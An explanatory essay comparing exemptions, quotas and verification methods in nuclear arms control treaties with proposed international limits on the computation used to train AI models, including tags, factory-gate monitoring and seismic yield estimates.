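# Exemptions and Quotas in Arms Control Agreements and in a Compute Limit for AI Training

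## What exemptions are and what inspectors must check

In an arms control agreement, states agree to limit, reduce or give up certain weapons, or the materials and activities used to make them. Many of these agreements contain exemptions, which allow parties to do or keep something that the main rule would otherwise restrict. An exemption may leave a small amount unrestricted, permit a fixed number of items, or let one party keep what the others must give up. Diplomats have faced two questions about exemptions for more than sixty years, over nuclear tests, missiles and chemical weapons: whether an agreement that contains them can still bind its parties equally, and whether each party can still check that the others comply. The same questions now arise for artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers have proposed international limits on the computation that developers use to train AI models,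 and most of their proposals exempt training below some size.

### Five kinds of exemption

Most exemptions fall into five kinds. The nuclear examples here come from *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026), a history and guide for future negotiators. The AI examples come from a draft agreement between the United States and China, published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to stop the development of AI more capable than people. MIRI's *Summary* condenses the draft.

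- A *de minimis exemption* frees amounts or activities below a stated threshold. MIRI's draft leaves small clusters of AI chips alone, and with them most household computers.
- A *quota* gives a party a fixed number or amount of an otherwise restricted item. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union could each have two missile defence sites with up to 100 interceptors apiece, until a later protocol cut this to one site.
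- A *purpose exemption* depends on what the item or activity is for. The technical body in MIRI's draft could authorise specialised training for narrow safety or medical purposes.
- An *exempt class* is a type of weapon, equipment or activity that stays outside the rule in any amount. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and left underground tests free.
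- A *party-specific entitlement* belongs to some parties and not to others. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, obliges only the states without nuclear weapons to place all their peaceful nuclear material under international inspection.

These kinds of exemption overlap. For example, under MIRI's draft, an exemption for medical AI training depends on the training's purpose but also needs a decision by the technical body. A *carve-out* is permission for a named activity, which either the treaty's text or its governing body may grant.

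Some exemptions exist because the parties could not agree on how to check a full ban. In the talks that led to the 1963 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union first discussed banning all nuclear tests but could not agree on the number of on-site inspections. They settled for banning tests where each could monitor the other from a distance, which left underground tests exempt.

### How parties check one another

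Checking usually starts with a *declaration*, a party's formal statement of what it holds and where. Under the US–Soviet treaties that grew out of negotiations in the 1980s, the parties exchanged this data at regular intervals. They tracked each limited item, typically a missile or a bomber, from its entry in the records until it was destroyed or converted. Inspectors checked only some of the items, but enough to have an acceptable chance of catching a false entry.

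*National technical means* are the satellites, sensors and other intelligence tools that a state uses to check others without entering their territory. The ABM Treaty and the Limited Test Ban Treaty relied on them alone, and in most later treaties the parties also promised not to hide things from them. Inspectors on the ground can see more. In a *routine inspection*, they visit a declared site, often at short notice, and compare what they find with the declaration. In a *challenge inspection*, they visit a place outside the routine where another party suspects a breach. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for both. Some treaties also stationed inspectors permanently outside missile factories to count what left.

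A declaration can be correct and still incomplete, as became clear in 1991 when Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme came to light. Until then, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks civil nuclear programmes, had worked mainly with declared material in declared facilities and had little authority to establish that a state had left nothing out. South Africa, by contrast, dismantled its own nuclear weapons and gave the IAEA access at any time and in any place, so that the agency could reconstruct the whole past programme. Mayhew and colleagues point out that these are different objectives and require different degrees of intrusion. Few governments will offer such access, so the usual aim is the more modest one of *effective verification*, which means detecting a violation large enough to matter early enough to respond.

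A government that has detected a violation must also prove it to others, and it may be unwilling to show them how it got the evidence. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed in 1987, obliged both sides to destroy every ground-launched missile with a range between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It had on-site inspections, national technical means and a joint commission for disputes. It collapsed in 2019 after each side had accused the other of violations and the commission had failed to settle the matter. Mayhew and colleagues put much of the blame on the parties' failure to make full use of the commission, and they warn that parties become fixed in their positions once accusations are public.

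The INF Treaty banned the missiles it covered outright, yet an alleged violation still could not be proved. If an agreement has exemptions, an accused party can also admit the activity and claim that the agreement allows it. The strength of that defence depends on what inspectors must establish, which differs between kinds of exemption.

| Kind of exemption | What inspectors must establish | How a party could abuse it |
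|---|---|---|
| De minimis | The size of a holding or activity | Split one large activity into many small ones |
| Quota | The total across all sites | Keep extra items away from declared sites |
| Purpose | The actual use | Give prohibited work a permitted label |
| Exempt class | The type of item or activity | Design a restricted item to fit the exempt class |
| Party-specific | Who controls the item | Pass a restricted item through an entitled party |

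### Computation as the thing to limit

A current AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. In a *training run*, developers use specialised chips to run large amounts of data through the model and adjust the numbers step by step until it performs well. *Inference* is the use of the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Many of these chips can do both, so a busy data centre is not in itself evidence of training.

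A floating-point operation, or *FLOP*, is one step of arithmetic, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. An *H100-equivalent* is a unit of capacity equal to the computing power of one H100, a chip from the American company NVIDIA. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, a number format common in AI work. At that speed, one H100 completes roughly 8.5 × 10^19 FLOP in a day, and 10,000 of them would finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in about twelve days. Real runs take longer because the chips spend part of their time waiting for data. MIRI cites an estimate that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, the first of them OpenAI's GPT-4.

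The people who propose compute limits worry about a model's capabilities rather than the computation itself. They worry that a model could help someone build a biological weapon or attack computer networks, or could slip out of human control. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) accordingly defines pacing as control over when developers build AI above a specified capability level. But capability is hard to measure. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposals made since 2023, describes model testing as an immature science. Rewording a test question can change the result considerably, and no one can list in advance every way a model might do harm. The British government's AI safety institute has said that its tests could not certify a system as safe.

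Training computation is easier to regulate. Models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, a pattern researchers call scaling laws, and a developer can estimate the FLOP of a run before starting it. Unlike software, the chips are physical goods that few companies can make. MIRI observes that NVIDIA designs most AI chips and that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them on machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, produces. Most of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed therefore use training computation as a first filter, with thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP.

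This kind of filter has known weaknesses. Scaling laws are observed patterns and may not hold. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation, so a threshold that catches dangerous models this year may miss equally dangerous ones next year. The researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whom the review cites, would revise thresholds as often as every couple of months. Researchers also disagree about which computation to count. Some would count only the main training run, while others would add later refinement of the model and even inference.

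MIRI's draft would let developers train freely up to a *monitored threshold*. Above it, they must declare the run and accept supervision. Above a higher *ceiling*, set at 10^24 FLOP, nobody may train unless an exemption applies. Much of the checking would be familiar to a nuclear inspector, since it relies on declared facilities, national intelligence and challenge inspections. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would have to approve challenge inspections unanimously, which looks like a weakness. Unless the full text makes an exception for the accused party, either government could block an inspection of its own sites.

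Another approach limits what companies do with their chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log all their computation and reduce the share used for research on new capabilities. In its illustration, that share falls from 66 to 20 per cent, while 51 per cent of computation serves customers. This works like a purpose exemption for serving customers, and auditors would have to tell one workload from another. Dean and Larsen concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat basic logging, but argue that further measures could hold the error to about 6 per cent.

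### The political position in late 2026

All of these are proposals. At the end of November 2026, no international agreement limited the computation used to train AI, and public reporting showed no government negotiating one.

In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, along with a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com staff report, compares the two official wordings. They match almost exactly, except that the White House text has "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese text has "AI". Neither passage mentions a limit on training or on chips. Experts interviewed by the American state broadcaster VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a system of incident notification at most. Chris McGuire, a former National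 Security Council official, told a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the September summit might already have produced about as much as the relationship allowed.

Before the next summit, held in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the presidents met on 19 November, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has publicly explained how compliance would be monitored. Trump then told reporters that he and Xi Jinping would set up "joint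 guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. They could in principle include a compute limit, but Trump has also declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

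In the meantime, Washington is restricting China's computing power unilaterally. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that in the week of the Shenzhen meeting the Commerce Department tightened its rules on advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent capacity. Such export controls limit computation, but China has not consented to them and they do not limit American training.

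Two leading developers have also asked for limits, though using different measures. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits that would depend first on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. One of its suggested measures is perplexity, which tracks how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. On the same day Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, set out principles for American legislation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he would rather block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety than cap computing power. A treaty on those lines would address the real concern, but inspectors would have to rely on the tests that earlier authors found too immature, which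 led them to choose computation instead.

### Three tests for an exemption

The Limited Test Ban Treaty made breaches easy to distinguish from permitted conduct. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere spreads radioactive debris that distant sensors can detect, so no party could pass it off as a permitted underground test. By contrast, a training run just above a compute ceiling looks the same from outside the building as one just below it.

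One way to check whether an exemption leaves an agreement's main purpose intact is to suppose that every party uses it fully. Under the original ABM Treaty, each side would have had 200 interceptors against arsenals of thousands of warheads. That was too few for either government to hope to stop a retaliatory strike, so the exemption preserved the certainty of retaliation that the treaty existed to protect. The 1963 exemption for underground tests does worse by this measure, because it let the nuclear powers continue developing new weapons. Permitted holdings can also help a party prepare for a *breakout*, a rapid move from what an agreement allows to what it prohibits.

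Exemptions can benefit some parties more than others. The NPT's exemptions do this by design, but even an exemption open to everyone on the same terms can have unequal benefits. For example, states without nuclear weapons gained nothing from the freedom to test underground. Exemptions based on computation have a similar problem, because a developer with better algorithms gets a more capable model from the same number of FLOP.

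## Why a quota is harder to check than a ban

To check a quota, inspectors need to know how many items a party holds in total, which no single visit can show. Suppose a treaty allows a country 100 mobile missiles, and inspectors count 30 at one base in January, 40 at another in June and 50 at another in December. The counts add up to 120, but some missiles may have moved between visits and been counted twice. *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements* (Fetter and Garwin, 1989) uses these counts to show why separate inspections cannot settle a dispute about a total. Inspectors could get a firm figure by visiting every base at the same moment, but that would take a great many people and reveal to a potential attacker where every missile was.

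Under a ban, one confirmed sighting of a banned missile proves a violation, so nobody needs to know how many the country has. Under a quota, lawful activity can also provide cover for extra missiles. A country with 100 permitted missiles needs factories to replace them, depots to repair them, crews who train with them and test flights to keep them reliable, and all of these could also serve another 20 missiles. A satellite photo of a missile convoy would be evidence of a violation under a ban, but not under a quota. A government cheating on a ban would have to hide its factories, depots and training grounds as well as its missiles.

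Governments can estimate a total from satellite images and other intelligence, but these estimates have margins of error. If an estimate may be 10 per cent too high or too low, a force of 110 missiles could appear as 99 to 121, and a government accused of exceeding its quota can reply that the estimate is wrong. Fetter and Garwin warn that an apparent excess may only make people doubt the count. The problem was tolerable while treaties limited missile silos, bombers and submarines, which are hard to hide from satellites. Missiles on trucks are much harder to count because they move around and spend much of their time out of sight.

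### The 100 warheads that the INF Treaty nearly allowed

For nine months, the negotiators of the INF Treaty planned a quota rather than a ban. Their main concern was the SS-20, a Soviet missile that carried three warheads, was fired from a mobile launcher, and could reach any capital in Western Europe. The Soviet Union began to deploy it in 1976, and NATO responded from 1983 by deploying American Pershing II ballistic missiles and ground-launched cruise missiles. President Ronald Reagan had proposed in 1981 that both sides give up all such missiles, an idea known as the zero option. According to *Milestones*, a State Department history of American diplomacy, negotiators later discussed a token number of missiles for each side, while the United States hesitated to sign anything that left out the SS-20s in Asia.

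At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed that neither side would keep intermediate-range missiles in Europe. Each could keep 100 warheads elsewhere, the Soviet Union in its Asian territory and the United States on its own soil. The Soviet Union could therefore have about 33 SS-20s, and the United States up to 100 single-warhead missiles. The summit ended without a treaty because Gorbachev would accept the missile cuts only together with limits on the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile defence programme.

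Gorbachev dropped that condition in February 1987. His adviser Alexander Yakovlev had urged him to do so in a memorandum, which the National Security Archive, in *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019), considers the most powerful single argument for the change. Yakovlev argued mainly from American domestic politics, where a scandal over secret arms sales to Iran had weakened Reagan. In April Soviet negotiators presented a draft treaty that included on-site inspections. By then, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Nitze on INF Terminology*, Gorbachev had also offered to eliminate the shorter-range Soviet missiles based in Europe.

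American officials argued for removing the 100 warheads still in the plan, and much of their case concerned verification. If the Soviet Union kept 33 SS-20s in Asia, it could lawfully keep the factories, depots and trained crews that a larger force would need. A sighting of an SS-20 in Siberia would not prove a violation, since the missile could be one of the 33. Because the SS-20 was mobile, the Soviet Union could also move any extra missiles hidden among the permitted ones west in a crisis.

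There were other reasons to remove the quota. Japan and China did not want to stay within range of Soviet missiles when Europe no longer was. In ADST's oral history *The INF Treaty, Part II* (2016), American diplomats recalled that the SS-20s aimed at Asia were one of the two main obstacles in the talks. The United States had no missiles in Asia to trade for them, and the Soviet side thought the American demand was unfair.

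In July 1987 Gorbachev gave up the 100 warheads, along with the shorter-range missiles in Asia. He presented this as a response to the worries of Asian governments, so easier verification does not fully explain the decision. But the move to zero did simplify the checking. In August the Reagan administration dropped its demand for the right to inspect any suspect site in either country, partly on the ground that a total ban needed less intrusive checks. American agencies and companies were also uneasy about Soviet inspectors in their own buildings. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty in December. By the end of the three-year elimination period, according to Brookings (2016), the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

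### The factory gate at Votkinsk

Even this ban left the Soviet Union with a lawful activity that could hide a violation. A plant at Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 and also assembled the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the INF Treaty did not restrict. The first stages of the two missiles looked much alike from the outside. The treaty let the Soviet Union keep making the SS-25's first stage, provided that it was not interchangeable with the SS-20's and that no other stage of the SS-25 resembled a stage of the SS-20. As a result, a long canister leaving the plant by rail could in principle hold either missile, and an observer could not tell which.

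The two governments dealt with this by stationing inspectors at the gate. From July 1988, up to 30 Americans lived at Votkinsk and watched the exits round the clock. They could examine any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, X-ray departing canisters, and require the Soviet side to open up to eight canisters a year. The treaty gave them these rights for up to 13 years. The Soviet Union received matching rights at a former missile plant in Magna, Utah, even though the United States made no missile that raised the same problem.

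American inspectors also needed to tell the two missiles apart in the field, which they did by measuring radiation near closed canisters. Fetter and Oelrich explain in *Verifying a Prohibition on Nuclear Weapons* that the material in a nuclear warhead emits a small number of neutrons, which pass through the canister wall. An SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 only one, so the readings differed, and the inspectors never had to look at the missile itself.

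The INF Treaty required inspectors to confirm the declared stock of most of the missiles it covered, watch its destruction and then occasionally visit declared sites. But because the treaty permitted one rocket stage that resembled a banned one, it also required a permanent post for foreign inspectors at a Soviet defence plant. This was affordable because large missiles leave a factory by very few routes. Fetter and Garwin considered similar monitoring around the areas where mobile missiles operate. They estimated that ten areas with 100 missiles each would need a perimeter of at least 2,000 kilometres, with sensors and fencing that might cost a million dollars a kilometre.

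### Turning a quota into a ban on untagged items

Fetter and Garwin were looking for a way to give a quota some of the advantages of a ban. In their scheme, the inspecting side makes exactly as many tags as the treaty allows weapons, and each permitted weapon gets one. Any weapon without a valid tag is then illegal. A quota of 100 missiles becomes a ban on untagged missiles, and a single sighting is once again enough to prove a violation. (Proposals to register AI chips apply the same idea to computing hardware.)

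Suppose that a country has 100 tagged missiles and 10 untagged ones, all using the same bases and roads. Inspectors check a missile at random on 20 occasions and may come across the same missile more than once. On each occasion, the chance that the missile has a tag is 100/110. The chance that all 20 have tags is (100/110)^20, or about 15 per cent. The chance of finding at least one untagged missile is therefore:

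1 − (100/110)^20 ≈ 0.85

If the inspectors never checked the same missile twice, the figure would rise to about 88 per cent. Without tags, every missile in the same 20 checks would look lawful.

The result depends on tags that the inspected country cannot copy. *Tags* (Fetter and Garwin, 1990) gives the example of a country that has 20,000 tanks with numbers painted on their sides, spread evenly over 50 sites. The country secretly adds 10 per cent more tanks with duplicate numbers and keeps matching tanks at separate sites. Inspectors can prove a violation only by finding the same number at two sites. If they visit two sites a week and check a tenth of the tanks at each, their chance of finding a match is about 1.4 per cent a week, so they need about a year to reach a 50 per cent chance.

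If the tags cannot be copied, any extra tank lacks a valid one and is evidence of a violation by itself. Inspectors who check 40 tanks out of 440 in a single visit to one site then have a 98 per cent chance of exposing the violation.

Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, developed one such tag, which consists of glitter paint over a serial number. The flakes settle at random, so each patch reflects light in a pattern that nobody can reproduce, and inspectors compare it with an earlier photograph. The tag must also be on an essential part. A country could unbolt a tagged fender and move it from tank to tank to get untagged tanks past the inspectors, so the tag belongs on the turret. A tag also shouldn't reveal where the weapon is. An electronic tag that broadcast its position would make counting easy, but an attacker could use the signal to target the weapon.

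The 85 per cent chance of detection in the missile example also depends on the untagged missiles being mixed with the tagged ones. If the country keeps all ten in a warehouse that inspectors never enter, they will find only tagged missiles, however many checks they make. If it keeps nine there and mixes one with the tagged missiles, 20 checks have only an 18 per cent chance of finding it.

Fetter and Garwin acknowledge that a government could use its tagged tanks in peacetime and hide a second, untagged stock until shortly before a war. A country can hide banned weapons too, but under a quota its troops can practise on the lawful weapons and will know how to use the hidden ones when the time comes. Fetter and Garwin call this difference decisive. Tags restore the clear proof of a violation that a ban offers, but the lawful weapons still provide much of the cover for cheating.

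Tags would still make a hidden stock harder to keep. If inspectors check tags at the entrances to declared depots and test ranges, untagged missiles cannot go there for repair or testing, and the cheating government needs separate facilities and people it can trust to keep quiet. Inspectors could also search the areas where mobile missiles operate. Fetter and Garwin imagine 100 untagged missiles in such an area. Each inspection covers 1 per cent of the ground and has a 20 per cent chance of finding each missile there. With four inspections a year, the chance of finding at least one untagged missile within two years is about 80 per cent, however many tagged missiles the treaty allows. But this calculation again assumes that the untagged missiles are in the area. In *A Fresh Look at the Buddy-Tag Concept* (2016), Glaser, DeLand and colleagues write that there is "no silver bullet" for showing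 that no warheads exist outside the verification system.

A government would also try to keep inspectors away from anything it was hiding. Fetter and Garwin think it unlikely that inspectors would ever find an untagged missile during an official visit, because the host would delay or refuse the visit first. They add that tags could even make it harder to persuade other governments of a violation, because those governments might come to accept only an untagged weapon as evidence and discount a refusal. The inspecting side would probably have to act on delays, refusals and suspicious movements, all of which a guilty government can explain away.

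### Identifiers in START and New START

The treaties that later limited long-range nuclear weapons used a simpler tag than a patch of glitter. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in 1991, gave a number to each intercontinental missile designed for a mobile launcher. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers*, this was a non-repeating production number, which the inspected party applied with its own technology.

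These identifiers were useful mainly because each side's declarations listed them, along with the location of each missile. An inspector could compare the number on a missile with the list, and the other government had to explain any number that was missing from the list or belonged to a missile at another base. Using duplicate numbers to cheat was riskier than in the tank example, because an inspector could detect a duplicate without finding both copies.

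New START, which replaced START I and entered into force in February 2011, extended identifiers to every intercontinental missile, submarine-launched missile and heavy bomber. It allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could not easily read the identifier on a missile inside a submarine's launch tube. The U.S. Department of Defense's *New START BCC Plenary Statements (from BCC VI)* (2013) record American and Russian delegates discussing how to copy the identifier onto the launcher.

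Woolf (2011) reported to the US Congress, in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, that many analysts in both countries had supported a new treaty partly to keep elements of START I's verification system. New START did not keep all of them. American inspectors had been stationed at Votkinsk under START I, which limited the SS-25 and later mobile missiles. They left when that treaty expired in December 2009, and New START did not bring them back.

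The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* defended the new system on the grounds that identifiers still tracked mobile missiles, inspectors still checked them at their bases, and Russia had only 35 facilities to inspect, compared with about 70 under START I. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* called the loss of production monitoring one of the treaty's most serious weaknesses and doubted that the United States could detect a secret force. The two reports disagree because the methods cover different missiles. Identifiers let inspectors check the missiles that Russia had declared, but inspectors at the factory gate would also have seen undeclared missiles, which are the most likely to end up in a hidden stock.

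Missile identifiers did not show how many warheads each missile carried either. START I counted every missile of a given type as carrying the largest number of warheads its owner had tested on it, so each of Russia's heavy SS-18s counted as ten warheads. Under New START, inspectors counted the objects on the front of selected missiles and determined which were not nuclear. Gottemoeller, who had reason to favor the treaty as its chief American negotiator, writes in *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations* that this gave a better picture of what Russia had actually deployed. The treaty did not limit warheads in storage or require identifiers for them.

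*Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions* (DeLand, Glaser and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to count stored warheads without touching them. The owner keeps a separate "buddy tag" near each warhead and must produce a tag for every warhead at a site on short notice. A sensor in the tag shows whether anyone has moved it since the inspectors announced the visit, which stops the owner from rushing spare tags to a site that has too many warheads.

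American and Russian inspectors stopped visiting each other's bases in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and the visits never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. For almost six years before it expired, no foreign inspector read an identifier on a missile.

### "No gas" and "some gas"

Apart from the problem of counting, a ban may be easier than a quota for enemies to settle on without negotiating. The main powers in Europe held large stocks of poison gas throughout the Second World War but did not use them in battle. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling suggested that a rule of "no gas" could hold because it was so simple. Each side could expect the other to think of it, even though they could hardly communicate. A rule of "some gas" would have raised questions about how much,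 where and against whom, and the two sides would have had little hope of reaching the same answers.

Diplomats do not have to guess at a limit, because they can write "100 warheads" into a treaty, which is as definite as zero. But Schelling's point still applies after the treaty is signed. A breach of "no missiles" is harder to overlook than a breach of a quota. When a rule permits some missiles, a government that sees one more has to work out whether it exceeds the limit, and a government that wants to avoid a confrontation can easily find reasons to think it does not.

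A ban is clear only if it clearly defines what it bans. The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles by range, so both sides had to agree on the range of any missile they saw, and they disagreed from the start. *Rising from the Ashes* (Thielmann, Meier and Zagorski 2019) reports lasting resentment in the Russian military that Gorbachev had included the SS-23, which the Soviet side said could not fly 500 kilometres.

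The dispute that ended the treaty concerned the range of another Russian missile, the 9M729. Gottemoeller raised the missile with Russian officials more than 20 times between 2013 and 2016, but they would not acknowledge that it existed. They later acknowledged it but denied that it had an intermediate range. The United States persuaded all its NATO allies that the missile violated the treaty. The right to routine inspections had expired in 2001, ten years after the last missiles were destroyed. Thielmann and colleagues thought that experts from each side could have settled the matter by examining the disputed weapons, but the two governments never arranged it.

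Tags would not have helped with a disagreement of this kind. Fetter and Garwin make the same point about a limit on soldiers under which each soldier would carry an identity card with a thumbprint. If inspectors found an armed man in uniform without a card, his government could say that he was a police officer or a customs guard. A ban on soldiers would have the same problem, so a ban with a vague definition can be harder to check than a quota with a precise one.

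### How many hidden weapons would matter

Schelling also helped develop the main argument for quotas. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), he and the political scientist Morton Halperin considered how much a country could gain by cheating at different levels of armament. A small hidden stock could be decisive if both sides have disarmed almost completely, but a cheater must hide a great many weapons to gain a real advantage if both lawfully keep large, well-protected forces. On this view, a generous quota makes an agreement easier to accept, because neither side has to worry about a few hidden weapons.

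New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. In *Why Not Nuclear Disarmament?*, Ford (2010) doubts that American security would have been at serious risk if Russia had secretly deployed 1,566, an excess of 16 warheads, or about 1 per cent. But Ford argues that 16 secret warheads would be an enormous advantage in a world where nobody else had any, and that even one might matter a great deal if its owner could deliver it to a foreign capital.

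Both arguments can be judged by the standard of effective verification, which requires detecting any violation that matters in time to respond. Paul Nitze, a senior American arms negotiator, applied this standard to the INF Treaty in hearings before the US Senate. James Baker, as secretary of state, later added that verification should reveal patterns of small violations that posed no immediate danger. Whether verification is effective therefore depends on the smallest violation that would matter and how long a response would take, as well as on what inspectors can see.

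The chance of detecting a violation rises with its size. Suppose inspectors and intelligence agencies have a 1 per cent chance each year of finding any given hidden weapon, and the finds are independent. Then the chance of finding at least one of *n* hidden weapons within a year is 1 − 0.99^*n*.

| Hidden weapons | Chance of finding at least one within a year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 16 | 15% |
| 100 | 63% |
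| 300 | 95% |

The same inspectors would probably detect a violation of 300 weapons but would be very unlikely to detect a violation of one. The calculation may overestimate their chances, since a government might hide all its illegal weapons in one bunker, where inspectors would find either all of them or none. It also assumes that anyone who finds a weapon can tell that it is illegal, which is possible under a ban or a reliable system of tags. Under a quota without tags, an inspector could see all 300 weapons without realizing that they were illegal.

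The INF Treaty had two advantages. It banned every missile in its category, so a sighting was strong evidence of a violation. Each side also still had about 12,000 deployed long-range warheads outside that category, so a few hidden SS-20s would have been a serious breach of faith but would hardly have changed what either side could do to the other. The treaty could therefore tolerate a small failure of detection.

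The Reykjavik quota would have made violations harder to prove without making them less dangerous. A few hidden SS-20s were tolerable because each side had thousands of long-range weapons, and another 100 permitted warheads would have made almost no difference to that. In this case, the argument for a ban was much stronger than the argument for a quota. New START, by contrast, covered the long-range forces themselves. Neither government was willing to give those up, and both kept so many weapons that small errors in the count were tolerable.

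Under complete nuclear disarmament, any nuclear weapon would prove a violation, but a hidden one would matter more because no permitted force would remain to make it unimportant. Ford concludes that verification would need a margin of error of nearly zero, and he can hardly imagine a harder test of it.

Fetter and Oelrich disagree with him about how many weapons would matter. They argue that a violator would need dozens to stop other countries from retaliating with conventional forces or rebuilding their own arsenals, and dozens more to allow for losses and failures. A militarily significant violation would therefore involve between several dozen and 100 weapons. In about 50 crises between 1945 and 2005 in which only one side had nuclear weapons, that side got its way about three-quarters of the time, but Fetter and Oelrich find no case in which the nuclear weapons clearly decided the outcome.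 Superior conventional forces were enough to explain all but one of these successes.

This evidence gives some reason to doubt that a single hidden bomb would let its owner dictate terms, but it is a weaker guide to a disarmed world. Fetter and Oelrich admit that nuclear weapons may have prevented other crises from starting, which their list could not show. Most of the crises also happened when several countries had nuclear weapons, so a government considering using one had to think about how the others would react. After disarmament, a violator would have less to fear at first. Fetter and Oelrich estimate that once it revealed its weapons, other countries would need six months to two years to rebuild theirs.

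The outcome then depends on whether those countries could hold out until they had rebuilt their arsenals. Ford also lists rapid rebuilding, along with widespread missile defences, among the few things that might make complete disarmament safe enough. But former nuclear powers could rebuild quickly only if the agreement let them keep some of the materials, facilities and skilled people that weapons require. Such an exemption would leave each of them closer to a breakout of its own, and inspectors would again have to find hidden weapons work among permitted activities.

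## Thresholds that leave small nuclear tests free

Nuclear tests are easier to count than missiles because seismometers in other countries record the shaking from an underground explosion. A government can seldom hide a large test. When a treaty bans only tests above a certain size, governments argue about how large each explosion was. The United States and the Soviet Union argued about this for most of the 16 years after 1974, when they agreed to stop underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons, the explosive power of 150,000 tons of TNT.

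### The 150-kiloton limit

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), better known as the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, applied from 31 March 1976. Besides the 150-kiloton limit, it required each side to keep the number of its tests "to a minimum", which the text did not define. The parties were to monitor each other by national technical means, mainly seismometers, and keep negotiating towards a complete ban.

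The 150-kiloton limit permitted tests about ten times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, which were small only by the standards of the time. According to van der Vink and Paine's *The Politics of Verification* (1993), the American arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons. President Nixon proposed 100 when he arrived in Moscow, and his secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, raised this to 150 after hearing overnight that the defence secretary would accept nothing lower. Foreign seismometers could monitor a limit at any of the three levels, so van der Vink and Paine think the Americans chose 150 because it would disturb their weapons programme least. The limit also removed a Soviet advantage in conducting very large tests, since the Soviet Union had an isolated site in the Arctic, whereas such tests in Nevada damaged buildings in Las Vegas.

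Both sides also had almost two years before the limit took effect. The United States used that time to test warheads at roughly two to seven times the future limit, and assumed that the Soviet Union was doing the same. Over the next 14 years, before the two countries ratified the treaty, the United States conducted about 220 further tests and the Soviet Union about 278. Their promise to keep the number of tests to a minimum evidently had little effect on either country.

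### From a tremor to a yield

Seismologists estimate the yield of a distant explosion in two steps. They first calculate a magnitude from the P wave, a compression wave that travels through the body of the Earth and arrives before the others:

m = log(A/T) + B

Here A is the largest ground movement in the first few seconds, in nanometres, T is the length of one cycle of the wave in seconds, and B corrects for the distance to the seismometer. They average this figure over many stations and then convert it into a yield Y, in kilotons, with a second formula:

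m = a + b log Y + c

The constants a and b come from American tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara whose yields were known. The United States keeps the values of a and b secret. The last term, c, corrects for differences in geology between test sites.

Because the scale is logarithmic, a small error in magnitude becomes a large error in yield. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by technical advisers to the US Congress, gives a formula for another kind of wave, which travels through the Earth's crust. For explosions in wet rock like that in Nevada, the magnitude is:

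m = 3.943 + 1.124 log Y − 0.0829 (log Y)²

By this formula, a 150-kiloton test has a magnitude of about 6.00 and a 300-kiloton test about 6.22. Before seismologists correct for the rock under each station, P-wave readings of one explosion typically vary between stations by more than the 0.22 that doubling the yield adds.

Geology caused the worst error. The rock deep under Nevada is hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The main Soviet test site, in eastern Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that transmits the wave strongly. A Soviet explosion therefore looked larger from abroad than an American one of the same yield. The United States had seen this effect on its own territory in 1965, when it exploded an 80-kiloton device under an Alaskan island and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

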